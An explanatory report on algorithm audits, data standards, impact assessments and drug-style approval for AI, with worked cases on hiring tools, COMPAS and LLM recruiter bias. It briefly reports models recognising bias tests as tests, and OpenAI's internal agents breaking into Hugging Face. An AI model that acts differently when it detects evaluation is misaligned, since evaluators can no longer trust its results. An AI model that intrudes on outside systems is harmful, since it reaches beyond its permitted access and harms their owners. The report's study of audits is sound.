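# Algorithm audits, dataset standards and impact assessments, and whether AI can be regulated like new drugs

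## What audits, data standards, impact assessments and drug trials are

Algorithm audits, dataset quality standards and impact assessments provide evidence about an artificial intelligence (AI) system, so that regulators, courts or the public can hold someone to account for what it does. An algorithm audit is a structured check of the system, or of the organisation that makes or uses it, against stated criteria. A dataset quality standard sets out how developers must collect, clean, measure and describe the data from which a system learns. An impact assessment is a written forecast of a system's effects on people, with planned safeguards. The developer or user prepares it before the system goes into use and updates it later.

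In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted evidence from drug trials that the medicine is safe and works. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) recounts how scholars and AI executives have proposed a similar approval requirement for algorithms since 2017.

A hypothetical hiring tool helps to distinguish the methods. Suppose a city government fills 400 vacancies a year and receives about 100 applications for each. It buys a ranking tool from a software company, which trained the tool on ten years of the city's past applications, its hiring decisions and managers' later ratings of the people hired. The tool scores each new application, and recruiters interview the ten people at the top of the list. The company is the developer and the city is the user. The applicants, who have a great deal to lose,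 are what the AI Now Institute calls the "subjects" of the system.

| | Algorithm audit | Dataset quality standard | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the tool, or the organisation behind it, meet the criteria? | Are the data good enough to train this tool? | Whom could the tool harm, how badly, and what will the city do about it? |
| When | Once a working version exists, and again after updates | While the company gathers and prepares data, and at each retraining | Before the city starts using the tool, with later updates |
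| Who | The company or city, a hired firm, a regulator, or outsiders | A standards body writes it; the company's data staff apply it | The city, the company, or both |
| Resulting document | A report of the checks and their results | A record of the data's sources, measured quality and known gaps | A list of risks with a safeguard for each |

### Kinds of audit

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) describes auditing as a structured process that compares an entity's past or present behaviour with predefined standards, regulations or norms. For the ranking tool, an auditor might start from discrimination law and check whether women reach the interview list as often as men. The usual measure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group.

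How much auditors can see depends on who they are. A company's own staff can read the code, the training data and the minutes of design meetings, but they report to the managers whose work they are checking. A hired firm is more independent, but sees only what its client agrees to show. Researchers, journalists and campaign groups often audit without anyone's permission. They usually have to treat the system as a black box, feeding it inputs and studying the outputs. In the city's case, they could submit pairs of fictitious applications. The term "third-party audit" covers both hired firms and uninvited outsiders, since neither made the tool nor uses it. Regulators can go further than either where they have legal powers. Britain's competition authority, for example, can require a business to hand over data and code, according to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms*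 (2022), a discussion paper from four British regulators.

Audits also differ in their object. Mökander separates technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's properties and outputs, from process-oriented audits, which examine how a company governs itself and controls quality. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum cuts the field slightly more finely:

- In a *governance audit*, the auditor looks at the organisation. Does the company have a written procedure for testing each new version of the ranking tool, and did anyone follow it? Do the city's recruiters ever depart from the ranking, or do they simply accept it?
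- In an *empirical audit*, the auditor measures the system's effects from its inputs and outputs. Who gets onto the interview list?
- In a *technical audit*, the auditor opens the system up and studies its data, code and method. What did the company train the tool to predict: that the city would hire a person, or that a manager would later rate that person highly?

An empirical audit can turn up a problem without explaining it, so the regulators suggest it as a first step before a technical audit. They also note that an audit describes a system at one moment. If the company retrains the ranking tool next month on new applications, the earlier measurements may no longer hold.

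### What goes into a data standard and an impact assessment

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum distinguishes standards for building a system, standards for how auditors should work, and benchmarks for performance. Dataset quality standards belong to the first group, which includes rules such as a requirement that training data represent the relevant population. Experts from industry and universities write many of these standards through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Companies usually follow them voluntarily, but a regulator can designate a standard, and anyone who follows it is then presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirement.

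Much of the practical work is data cleaning, which means finding wrong, duplicate, missing or unwanted records and correcting or removing them. Someone applying a standard to the city's old applications would ask how many came from people over fifty, whether the same person appears twice under two spellings, and whether "hired" means the city made an offer or the applicant turned up for work. Managers rated only the people the city hired, so the data don't show how the rejected applicants would have done. Cleaning can't fill that gap, but a good record of the dataset would state it.

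The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) lists five usual components of an impact assessment: identifying risks, ranking them, planning how to reduce them, monitoring them and communicating them. In the city's case, the assessors might foresee that the tool will mark down applicants who left work for some years to care for a child. They would judge how likely and how serious that is, and perhaps plan for a recruiter to read a random sample of low-scoring applications every month. They would then name the person who tracks the results and decide what to publish. The format varies widely. Canada's federal government uses an online questionnaire about such things as the stakes of the decision and the vulnerability of the people affected. The answers set a risk level, which determines what else the department must do.

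### Why people confuse the terms

The term "audit" has two origins. One is the financial audit, a broad inspection of an organisation's books. Mökander dates its modern form to an 1844 British law that required company directors to give investors audited accounts. The other is the audit study, a field experiment that social scientists have used since the 1950s, often to detect discrimination. In a typical one, researchers send employers near-identical fictitious résumés under different names and count the replies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) attributes much of the confusion about the term to these two origins. Computer scientists often use "audit" to mean a narrow test of one hypothesis, while in everyday speech it suggests a comprehensive inspection. A city that announces an audit of its ranking tool may have commissioned a single comparison of selection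 rates or an inspection of the supplier lasting months.

"Impact assessment" has two meanings. In environmental and data protection law it is a forecast made before a project starts, but in public policy it is often a study of a measure's effects afterwards, which is more clearly called an "impact evaluation". As an example of the second kind, the Ada Lovelace Institute cites a Stanford study that compared children's outcomes before and after Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, adopted a risk score for child-welfare referrals.

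The two terms also overlap. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum uses "audit" for any assessment of an algorithm, and lists impact assessment among the methods of a governance audit. This makes some sense, because an auditor may well check whether the city wrote an assessment and kept the promises in it. But the auditor is then examining what the city has already done, whereas the people who wrote the assessment were making predictions, and the two jobs require different evidence.

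### How a drug reaches the American market

A company first studies a compound in cell cultures and animals to learn its chemical and physical properties and its effects on living things. This stage takes 2 to 6.5 years, according to the Merck Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*.

The company then applies for permission to test the drug on people. Its investigational new drug application contains animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, any earlier human results and the protocol, which is the plan of the proposed study. An FDA review team has 30 days to respond, according to the agency's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research. The team can let the trial start or impose a clinical hold, for instance because volunteers would face unreasonable risk or the investigators lack qualifications. Holds are rare, and reviewers more often send comments on the design. In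 June 2026 the FDA proposed a pilot programme to speed up this step and asked for public comment before starting it (*Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development*, 2026).

Human testing then proceeds in phases. The figures below are the FDA's own.

| Phase | Participants | Usual length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Find how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises | About 70% |
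| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Gather early evidence of effectiveness and more safety data | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug benefits a specific population; catch rarer and slower side effects | 25 to 30% |
| 4 | Several thousand patients | Varies | Learn more about safety and best use after approval | Not applicable |

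If each percentage applies to the drugs that passed the previous phase, only six or seven of every hundred that enter phase 1 get past phase 3. The sizes are typical rather than fixed. The federal regulation that defines the first three phases, eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, allows them to overlap.

A company with good phase 3 results submits a new drug application, which combines its findings from every stage. *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*, in the MSD Manuals, estimates that review takes six months to a year. Reviewers weigh safety and effectiveness together, because serious side effects may be acceptable in a drug for a fatal disease but not in one for a mild disease. They approve the drug for particular uses, which the label lists for doctors along with the dose and the known risks. The regulation requires phase 3 to provide an adequate basis for that label.

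Regulators continue to gather evidence after the drug goes on sale, which they call post-market monitoring. Doctors, insurers and manufacturers report suspected harms, and the FDA searches electronic health records for patterns that nobody has reported. More evidence comes from Phase 4 studies. Texas Woman's University's *Clinical Trials Phases* notes that companies agree to some of these studies and the FDA requires others.

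### Control groups, randomisation and endpoints

Many patients recover without treatment, so counting recoveries among people who took a drug reveals little about whether the drug works. Researchers need a control group of comparable patients who receive the current standard treatment or a placebo, a dummy with no active ingredient. The two groups must also be alike at the start. If doctors chose who got the new drug, they might give it to the stronger patients, and the drug would look better than it is. A randomised controlled trial avoids this by assigning patients to groups at random. With enough participants, the groups are then roughly equal in age, severity of illness and even traits nobody thought to measure, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the treatment.

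The endpoint is the outcome used to judge the trial, such as survival after two years. FDA staff and the company agree on it beforehand. Sometimes they accept a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measure used in place of the outcome patients care about, such as tumour shrinkage instead of longer survival.

Fixing the endpoint in advance matters because it limits the chance that a useless drug will appear to work. By the usual statistical threshold, that chance is 2.5% for any one outcome. If a company measured twenty unrelated outcomes and picked the best afterwards, it would rise to about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰).

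The same arithmetic explains why the FDA long relied on two successful trials. The probability that a useless drug passes both by luck is 0.025 × 0.025, which cuts the false positives among 10,000 useless drugs from 250 to about 6, as Prasad and Makary (2026) point out in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. Writing as FDA officials, they nonetheless announced that the default would become one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as data on the drug's mechanism or its effect in a related disease. The agency's revised draft guidance adopts the same position, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that one was already the most common number of studies behind an approval from 2017. The draft also allows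 reviewers to depart from the 2.5% threshold. They may accept a weaker result in some circumstances and may want a stronger one if the drug looked unlikely to work in the first place, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

### Why the power to refuse produces evidence

A single pivotal trial may cost $30 million to $150 million, according to estimates that Prasad and Makary cite, and it may show that the drug does not work. A company therefore has a reason not to run one voluntarily. Approval regulation removes that reason by preventing the company from earning anything from the drug until a regulator accepts the results. It puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, so nobody else has to wait for harm and then trace it back to the product.

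Congress built the system of drug regulation in stages, which the AI Now Institute traces to a series of scandals. A 1906 law dealt mainly with labels. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people, Congress required companies to apply to the FDA with proof that a drug was safe before marketing it. In 1962, it also required proof of effectiveness, after thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in countries that had approved it. A 2007 law made the FDA share the analysis behind its approvals and made companies share some of their data, so outside researchers now get part of the evidence.

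Unlike the other methods, the drug model would require a test of whether the city hires better staff with its ranking tool than without it, and whether any group of applicants loses out as a result. Applicants for the same job compete with one another, so it would make sense to randomise vacancies rather than people. Researchers would randomly assign 200 of the year's vacancies to recruiters who use the ranked list and 200 to recruiters who read applications as they do now. The endpoint, set before any applications arrived, might be the share of new staff who are still in post after a year and rated satisfactory by managers who do not know which method picked them. The researchers would also track the impact ratio, much as a drug trial tracks side effects. Under approval regulation, the company could not sell the tool until a regulator had accepted the results.

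## Tests of working systems by outsiders

A trial like that needs the city's cooperation. Outsiders seldom get it, so they usually have to test a system as a black box.

Companies used algorithms to favour their own products before the web existed. American Airlines launched SABRE, a computerised reservation system, in 1960, and travel agents came to use it to book flights on many airlines. American's staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they chose sorting rules that moved American's flights up. Agents and competitors eventually spotted that the top result was often a longer, more expensive American flight. The airline's president told Congress that the company had built the system to favour its own flights. In 1984 a federal regulator required reservation systems to disclose their sorting criteria to anyone who asked. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig,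 Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) retells the episode and sets out five ways to investigate internet platforms, whose owners rarely disclose anything comparable.

### Five designs and the access each needs

| Design | What the researcher needs | What it can establish | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | The source code, and usually the data it runs on | How the written rules treat a given input | Trade secrecy; published code also helps spammers |
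| User survey | Users willing to report or share what they saw | What happened to those users | No controlled comparison; poor memories; unrepresentative volunteers |
| Scraping | A script that sends many queries | What the system shows the public, in bulk | Terms of service; no random assignment |
| Fake accounts | Invented users who differ in one chosen trait | Whether that trait changes the output | Deception; false data in a live system; legal risk |
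| Recruited users | Paid or volunteer testers who follow instructions | Much the same as fake accounts, if the testers are otherwise alike | Cost; finding enough testers |

Sandvig and colleagues doubt that code review would reveal much, though it sounds like the most powerful of these methods. Programmers are unlikely to write a line that rejects applicants by race, and a harmful pattern may appear only when the code runs on particular data. When Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what it did, and some resorted to feeding it data and watching the result. The city's ranking tool would be even harder to read, because it learned its rules from old applications and stores them as numbers.

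Surveys don't interfere with the platform, but they can't isolate a cause. If women reported fewer interviews through the city's job site, the reason might be that they had applied for more competitive posts. Scraping gives better records of what a system displays. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used it to count 76,897 film categories on Netflix. But scraping can't isolate a cause either unless the researcher controls what varies between queries.

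In 2014 one member of Sandvig's team had legal advice that scraping almost certainly broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. The team therefore favoured a design that used recruited users, since a person paid to run a search is plainly a genuine user. Sandvig and other researchers later challenged the act in court, and in 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that merely breaking a website's terms of service is not a crime under it. Companies can still shut researchers out, as Facebook did in 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers were sharing the political advertisements they saw.

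### Paired tests

Researchers who test systems with fake accounts are adapting a social science method called the audit study, or paired test. In the 1970s economists at the US housing department used it to measure racial discrimination by landlords. Some researchers hire testers to apply in person, but two people always differ in more than race, and researchers who expect discrimination may subtly produce it. Written job applications that differ only in the name largely avoid both problems. Researchers randomly choose which version each employer receives, so a consistent difference in replies is an effect of the name.

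Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago this way. White-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones, a gap of 3.2 percentage points over the 6.5% callback rate for Black-sounding names, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives the gap in that study as 2.1 points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gives it as 1.6 points, adjusted for employer and occupation.

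The method also works on software. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney found that a Google search for a name was 25% more likely to bring up an advertisement hinting at an arrest if the name sounded Black rather than white, according to course slides from Penn HCI, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania.

A paired test supports only a narrow causal claim. A name also hints at education, income and citizenship, so the test measures the effect of everything a reader infers from the name. Algorithm audits also differ in aim from the housing studies, which estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords rather than judging any one of them. An algorithm audit usually singles out one company, which then has a strong reason to fight back.

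### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A paired test needs invented applicants. With figures on real ones, an auditor can calculate selection rates and the impact ratio:

selection rate = people selected ÷ people who applied

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Under the American four-fifths rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages one group more than another.

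Suppose a screening tool passes 180 of 600 men and 90 of 400 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.225 ÷ 0.30 = 0.75. To see whether luck could explain the gap, the auditor divides it by its expected random variation, using the overall pass rate of 27%:

z = (0.30 − 0.225) ÷ √(0.27 × 0.73 × (1/600 + 1/400)) ≈ 2.6

If the tool really passed both sexes at the same rate, a gap at least this large would appear in slightly under 1% of samples. If it instead passed 18 of 60 men and 9 of 40 women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but z would fall to 0.8, and chance alone would produce such a gap about 41% of the time.

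A range for the ratio is more informative than a pass or fail. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.60 to 0.93 in the large sample and about 0.38 to 1.50 in the small one. So the large sample makes equal pass rates implausible but doesn't establish that the tool's long-run ratio is below 0.8.

The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the tool is. A gap of two percentage points gives a ratio of 0.96 if 50% of the favoured group passes, and 0.60 if 5% does. Because real applicants differ in experience and qualifications, a low ratio doesn't show that the tool reacts to sex or race. A paired test can show that, but not how the tool treats the people who actually apply.

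The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, officials were to treat low ratios from small numbers with caution, and an employer could defend a low ratio by showing that the selection method was job-related. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on law, concluded that the guidelines embody an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) explains that employers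 can still be liable for unjustified disparities, because that liability doesn't depend on the guidelines. The rule's arithmetic also remains in use, for instance in New York City's audit law.

### The COMPAS dispute

In the best-known outside audit, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS in 2016, a risk score that American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to offend again. ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters checked who faced new charges within two years, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

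| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the two-year analysis | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows of percentages that the score was biased. Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied by pointing to the bottom row, which showed that a medium or high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. A judge who interpreted such a score the same way for everyone would therefore be right about equally often for each race.

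Both sets of figures are correct. They conflict because the two groups reoffended at different rates. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with 500 future reoffenders in group A and 200 in group B. Suppose that in each group a score flags 60% of the future reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In group A it flags 300 reoffenders and 200 others, or 40% of the people who would not have reoffended. In group B it flags 120 reoffenders and 80 others, or 10% of the people who would not have reoffended. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in either group, but people who would not have reoffended are four times as likely to be flagged in group A.

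Alexandra Chouldechova published the general relation in 2017. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, then

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and the miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag. If the reoffending rate differs between two groups, a score can't have the same precision, miss rate and false positive rate for both unless its predictions are perfect or it is trivially useless. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for calibrated scores, where people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group.

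The ProPublica audit established that the burden of false alarms fell unequally by race, which matters a great deal to people detained because of one. Whether the score was unfair depends on which errors a court ought to equalise, and no measurement can settle that. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) therefore oversimplifies when it still cites the audit as having revealed systemic racial bias. Both sides also counted new charges rather than new crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the gap between 51% and 39% partly reflects policing.

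### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled each picture by sex and skin type and submitted them all to products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women the error rates were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM, a gap that an average over all the faces would have mostly hidden.

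Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018 and published the results the next year as *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

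This is good evidence, but not proof, that naming a company can prompt it to fix a product. The first test did not include Amazon or Kairos, so they may have been improving too. The second test also reused the same photographs, and a company could do well on those without improving as much on snapshots in poor light.

### Language models as recruiters

Outsiders can test large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, fairly cheaply, since many developers let customers pay to send them text. Gao and colleagues copied the design that Kline, Rose and Walters had used to study human employers. They took 6,007 entry-level job postings, generated pairs of candidates who differed only in having a Black- or White-sounding name, and instructed 14 models to answer yes or no on whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model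 from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, or 2.1 percentage points, is close to the gap Kline and his co-authors found.

Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no statistically significant gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after correction for the number of models tested. The pattern for sex was similar, with GPT-3.5-turbo favouring men and ten of twelve later models favouring women. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected some models when training them to be less biased. That is plausible, but the audit included only one model from before 2024 and did not compare training methods.

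In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, fictitious job applications, credit files and emergency-room cases that differed only in the person's name. The models rated people one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four candidates side by side. After statistical correction, none of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant. The gap in callback rates was 0.2 percentage points, on a base rate of 56%.

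These results conflict less than they seem to. Gao and colleagues reported each model separately, and most of the gaps they found in later models were about one point or smaller. Both teams tested Qwen3.5-397B, a Chinese model that favoured Black names by one point in the larger audit. But Vohra and Ravikiran pooled their results across models, so if one model in five had a one-point gap and the rest had none, the pooled figure would move by only 0.2 points. They also added artificial gaps to some rankings to check what their method could detect. It recovered a gap of half a rank almost exactly, but could not distinguish gaps of a tenth of a rank or less from zero.

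Other disagreements come from what the auditor measures. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had five models, mostly older ones, estimate a salary. Every model gave the male version the higher average estimate, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Besides the name, the versions differed in courtesy titles, pronouns and stock descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Keita and colleagues then separated these cues on 300 résumés. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

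*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports bias against men in hiring and against women in pay. The models were more likely to hire women and rated them as better qualified, but recommended paying them less. An auditor who recorded only hiring decisions or only salaries would have found bias in just one direction.

The wording around an application can matter even more. Earlier studies suggested that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove the gaps. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that such instructions stopped working once the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.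 Vohra and Ravikiran used bare prompts, which may partly explain why they found so little.

A model may also recognise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under names from different racial groups, the models ranked them all equal. Asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The equal ranks do not necessarily conceal a racial preference, because the models also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby. But a test that is recognised this often is nearly worthless. When the researchers mixed the names among applications of varying quality, the models gave that description only 2% of the time. In these disguised rankings, the advantage of being listed first was about twice the largest racial difference, although the data were too noisy to show which effect was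 bigger.

Small average gaps can hide large effects on individuals. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a net gap of three points. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes a similar pattern in résumé summaries, where the name changes how a model frames identical content without consistently helping one group. Some of this is probably noise, since models don't always repeat an answer even at settings meant to make them do so, but that would make little difference to a rejected applicant.

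Overall, these audits provide fairly consistent evidence that recent models are slightly more likely to shortlist Black or female candidates, and little evidence that they are less likely to. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a similar preference for women in an earlier test of 22 models across 70 professions. The salary results point in the opposite direction, so it would be wrong to conclude that the models are generally fair or generally biased against men.

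### What an outside test leaves open

Audit results go out of date quickly. In Gao and colleagues' audit, OpenAI's models went from favouring White names to favouring Black names to no clear preference within three years. The problem is worse for online platforms because their content changes constantly, as Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) point out in *Auditing Algorithms: Understanding Algorithmic Systems from the Outside In*. An audit that starts after release may also find a problem only once it has spread, as Verma and colleagues warn.

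Auditors also find only the disparities they look for. Vohra and Ravikiran worked from twelve base applications in each field. Keita and colleagues covered six racial and ethnic groups, more than most, but only two genders. Audits of language models concentrate on race and sex, but a review of experiments on human employers, cited by Keita and colleagues, found discrimination against older and disabled applicants at least as severe as ethnic discrimination. A model could pass the usual tests and still give lower scores to applicants over fifty.

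An outside audit may not test the product that employers use. A commercial hiring tool adds its own instructions and filters to a model, and a recruiter may overrule the result. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Audits of general-purpose models cannot show whether those claims are true.

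Outsiders also usually cannot explain what they find. If the city's tool scored an application lower under a woman's name, the cause might be the old hiring decisions, the managers' ratings or something the company added later, and each would need a different fix. *Familiar methods can help to ensure trustworthy AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, distinguishes seven levels of access, from full disclosure down to indirect observation, and notes that auditors with more access can propose more precise fixes.

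The largest gap in these tests is that they don't measure what happens to people afterwards. Paired tests measure callbacks rather than jobs, and a lower salary estimate does harm only if an employer relies on it. ProPublica's comparison of scores with later charges did not measure how much the scores changed judges' decisions. An auditor would need the city's own records of interviews and appointments to find out whether the ranking tool changed who got hired.

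## Reviews inside the developer

A reviewer inside the company that built the city's ranking tool could investigate why it scored a woman's application lower by retraining the tool without the managers' ratings to see whether the gap disappeared, or by asking the engineers why they had used those ratings. Outsiders can't do either. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) points out that companies often protect training data and intermediate versions of a model as trade secrets.

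Inside access matters even more at companies that train general-purpose models, since much of what they run is not on sale. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four ways in which an accurate test of one product can mislead people about its maker:

- The company may run riskier models elsewhere, such as a research model or a customer's version with fewer restrictions.
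- It may change a filter, a tool or the model's standing instructions after the test, so that the same model behaves differently.
- Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when other software has it carry out a long chain of small tasks.
- Good security around the public product is little help if a thief can copy the model from a poorly guarded internal server.

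The first of these problems arose at OpenAI in July 2026, when AI agents the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Tests of OpenAI's public products could not have examined that prototype.

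### An internal audit, stage by stage

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed a procedure for a company's own audit team to follow before a product launch. They call it SMACTR, after its five stages.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for and whom it could harm | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
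| Mapping | Find out who built what, and start listing possible failures | Map of the people involved; report on staff interviews |
| Artifact collection | Gather the developers' records and chase missing ones | Checklist of records; model card; datasheet |
| Testing | Try to provoke the failures on the list | Test results; chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and agree on changes | Final risk analysis; mitigation plan; design history file; summary report |

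Two invented projects illustrate the procedure: a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and a tool that screens for child abuse.

In the scoping stage, the auditors read the product team's plan and the company's ethical principles but do little with the system itself. They then write the ethical review, ideally with independent experts and people from the groups most at risk. The accompanying social impact assessment covers how severe the harms could be. The photo booth might annoy or exclude some customers, while a mistake by the screening tool could break up a family or leave a child in danger.

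In the mapping stage, the auditors interview engineers and record who contributed what. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for examining the foreseeable ways a design could fail. The smile detector, for instance, might not work for some autistic people, or for people whose culture treats a photograph as a formal occasion.

During artifact collection, the auditors mostly gather documents. A model card describes how developers built a model, what it is for and how well it works for different groups. A datasheet is a similar document for a dataset. The datasheet for the photo booth's training pictures would show that 78% of the people in them were 45 or younger. If a document doesn't exist, the auditors may be able to make the product team write it.

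The auditors test the system only after this, using inputs chosen to trigger the failures they have listed. They might give the screening tool a range of family profiles to see whether it has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. The tests help them estimate how likely each failure is. The auditors combine that estimate with the severity from the earlier stages to rate each risk high, medium or low.

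In the reflection stage, the auditors and engineers agree on a mitigation plan. For the photo booth, they might retrain the model on more varied faces and turn the automatic trigger off by default. They might cancel the screening tool. All the documents go into a design history file. Raji and colleagues took this idea from American medical-device regulation, which requires manufacturers to keep evidence of how they developed a device and controlled its risks. The summary report condenses the file for the company's leaders.

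One of the hardest decisions is how large a gap in error rates to accept if the smile detector makes more errors with older customers. Raji and colleagues raise this question but don't set a threshold. Their examples are hypothetical, so they show how a team would carry out the audit, not how many faults it would catch. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that a company's own auditors find it hard to stay independent, and that an audit can turn into reputation management.

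### Assurance audits

One response is to have an outsider check the company's work against criteria that the company did not write. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, base their version on the financial audit, in which an accountant gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts follow the rules. In their "criterion audit", an independent auditor determines whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The criteria must be public, and specific enough that the evidence can clearly show whether the system meets each one. The auditors need accredited training, and at least some of the results must be published.

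An internal team using SMACTR looks for problems nobody has noticed and finishes with a list of risks and repairs. A criterion audit instead ends in a verdict that a regulator or customer can act on, but it will probably miss any problem the criteria don't mention.

Lam and colleagues allow auditors either to test the system themselves (direct assessment) or to examine the company's evidence about its own tests (indirect verification). In an indirect verification of the ranking tool, they might check that the company had calculated impact ratios from recent applications and that someone qualified had reviewed them, without repeating the calculation.

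Lam and colleagues favour indirect verification because it costs less when a company already has an internal audit team, and because it spares auditors from judging the rigour of their own tests. The cost argument is stronger, because a company that chooses its own tests can choose flattering ones, and an auditor who never runs the system may not notice. Lam and colleagues concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. They also have a commercial interest, since they are affiliated with BABL AI, which has used the framework for the audits New York City requires of hiring software.

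### The AstraZeneca audit of 2021

AstraZeneca, a drug company with more than 76,000 employees, hired a professional services firm in late 2021 to audit its use of AI. Mökander and Floridi (2022) observed the company for 12 months, joined weekly meetings and interviewed 18 people, and they describe the audit in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*.

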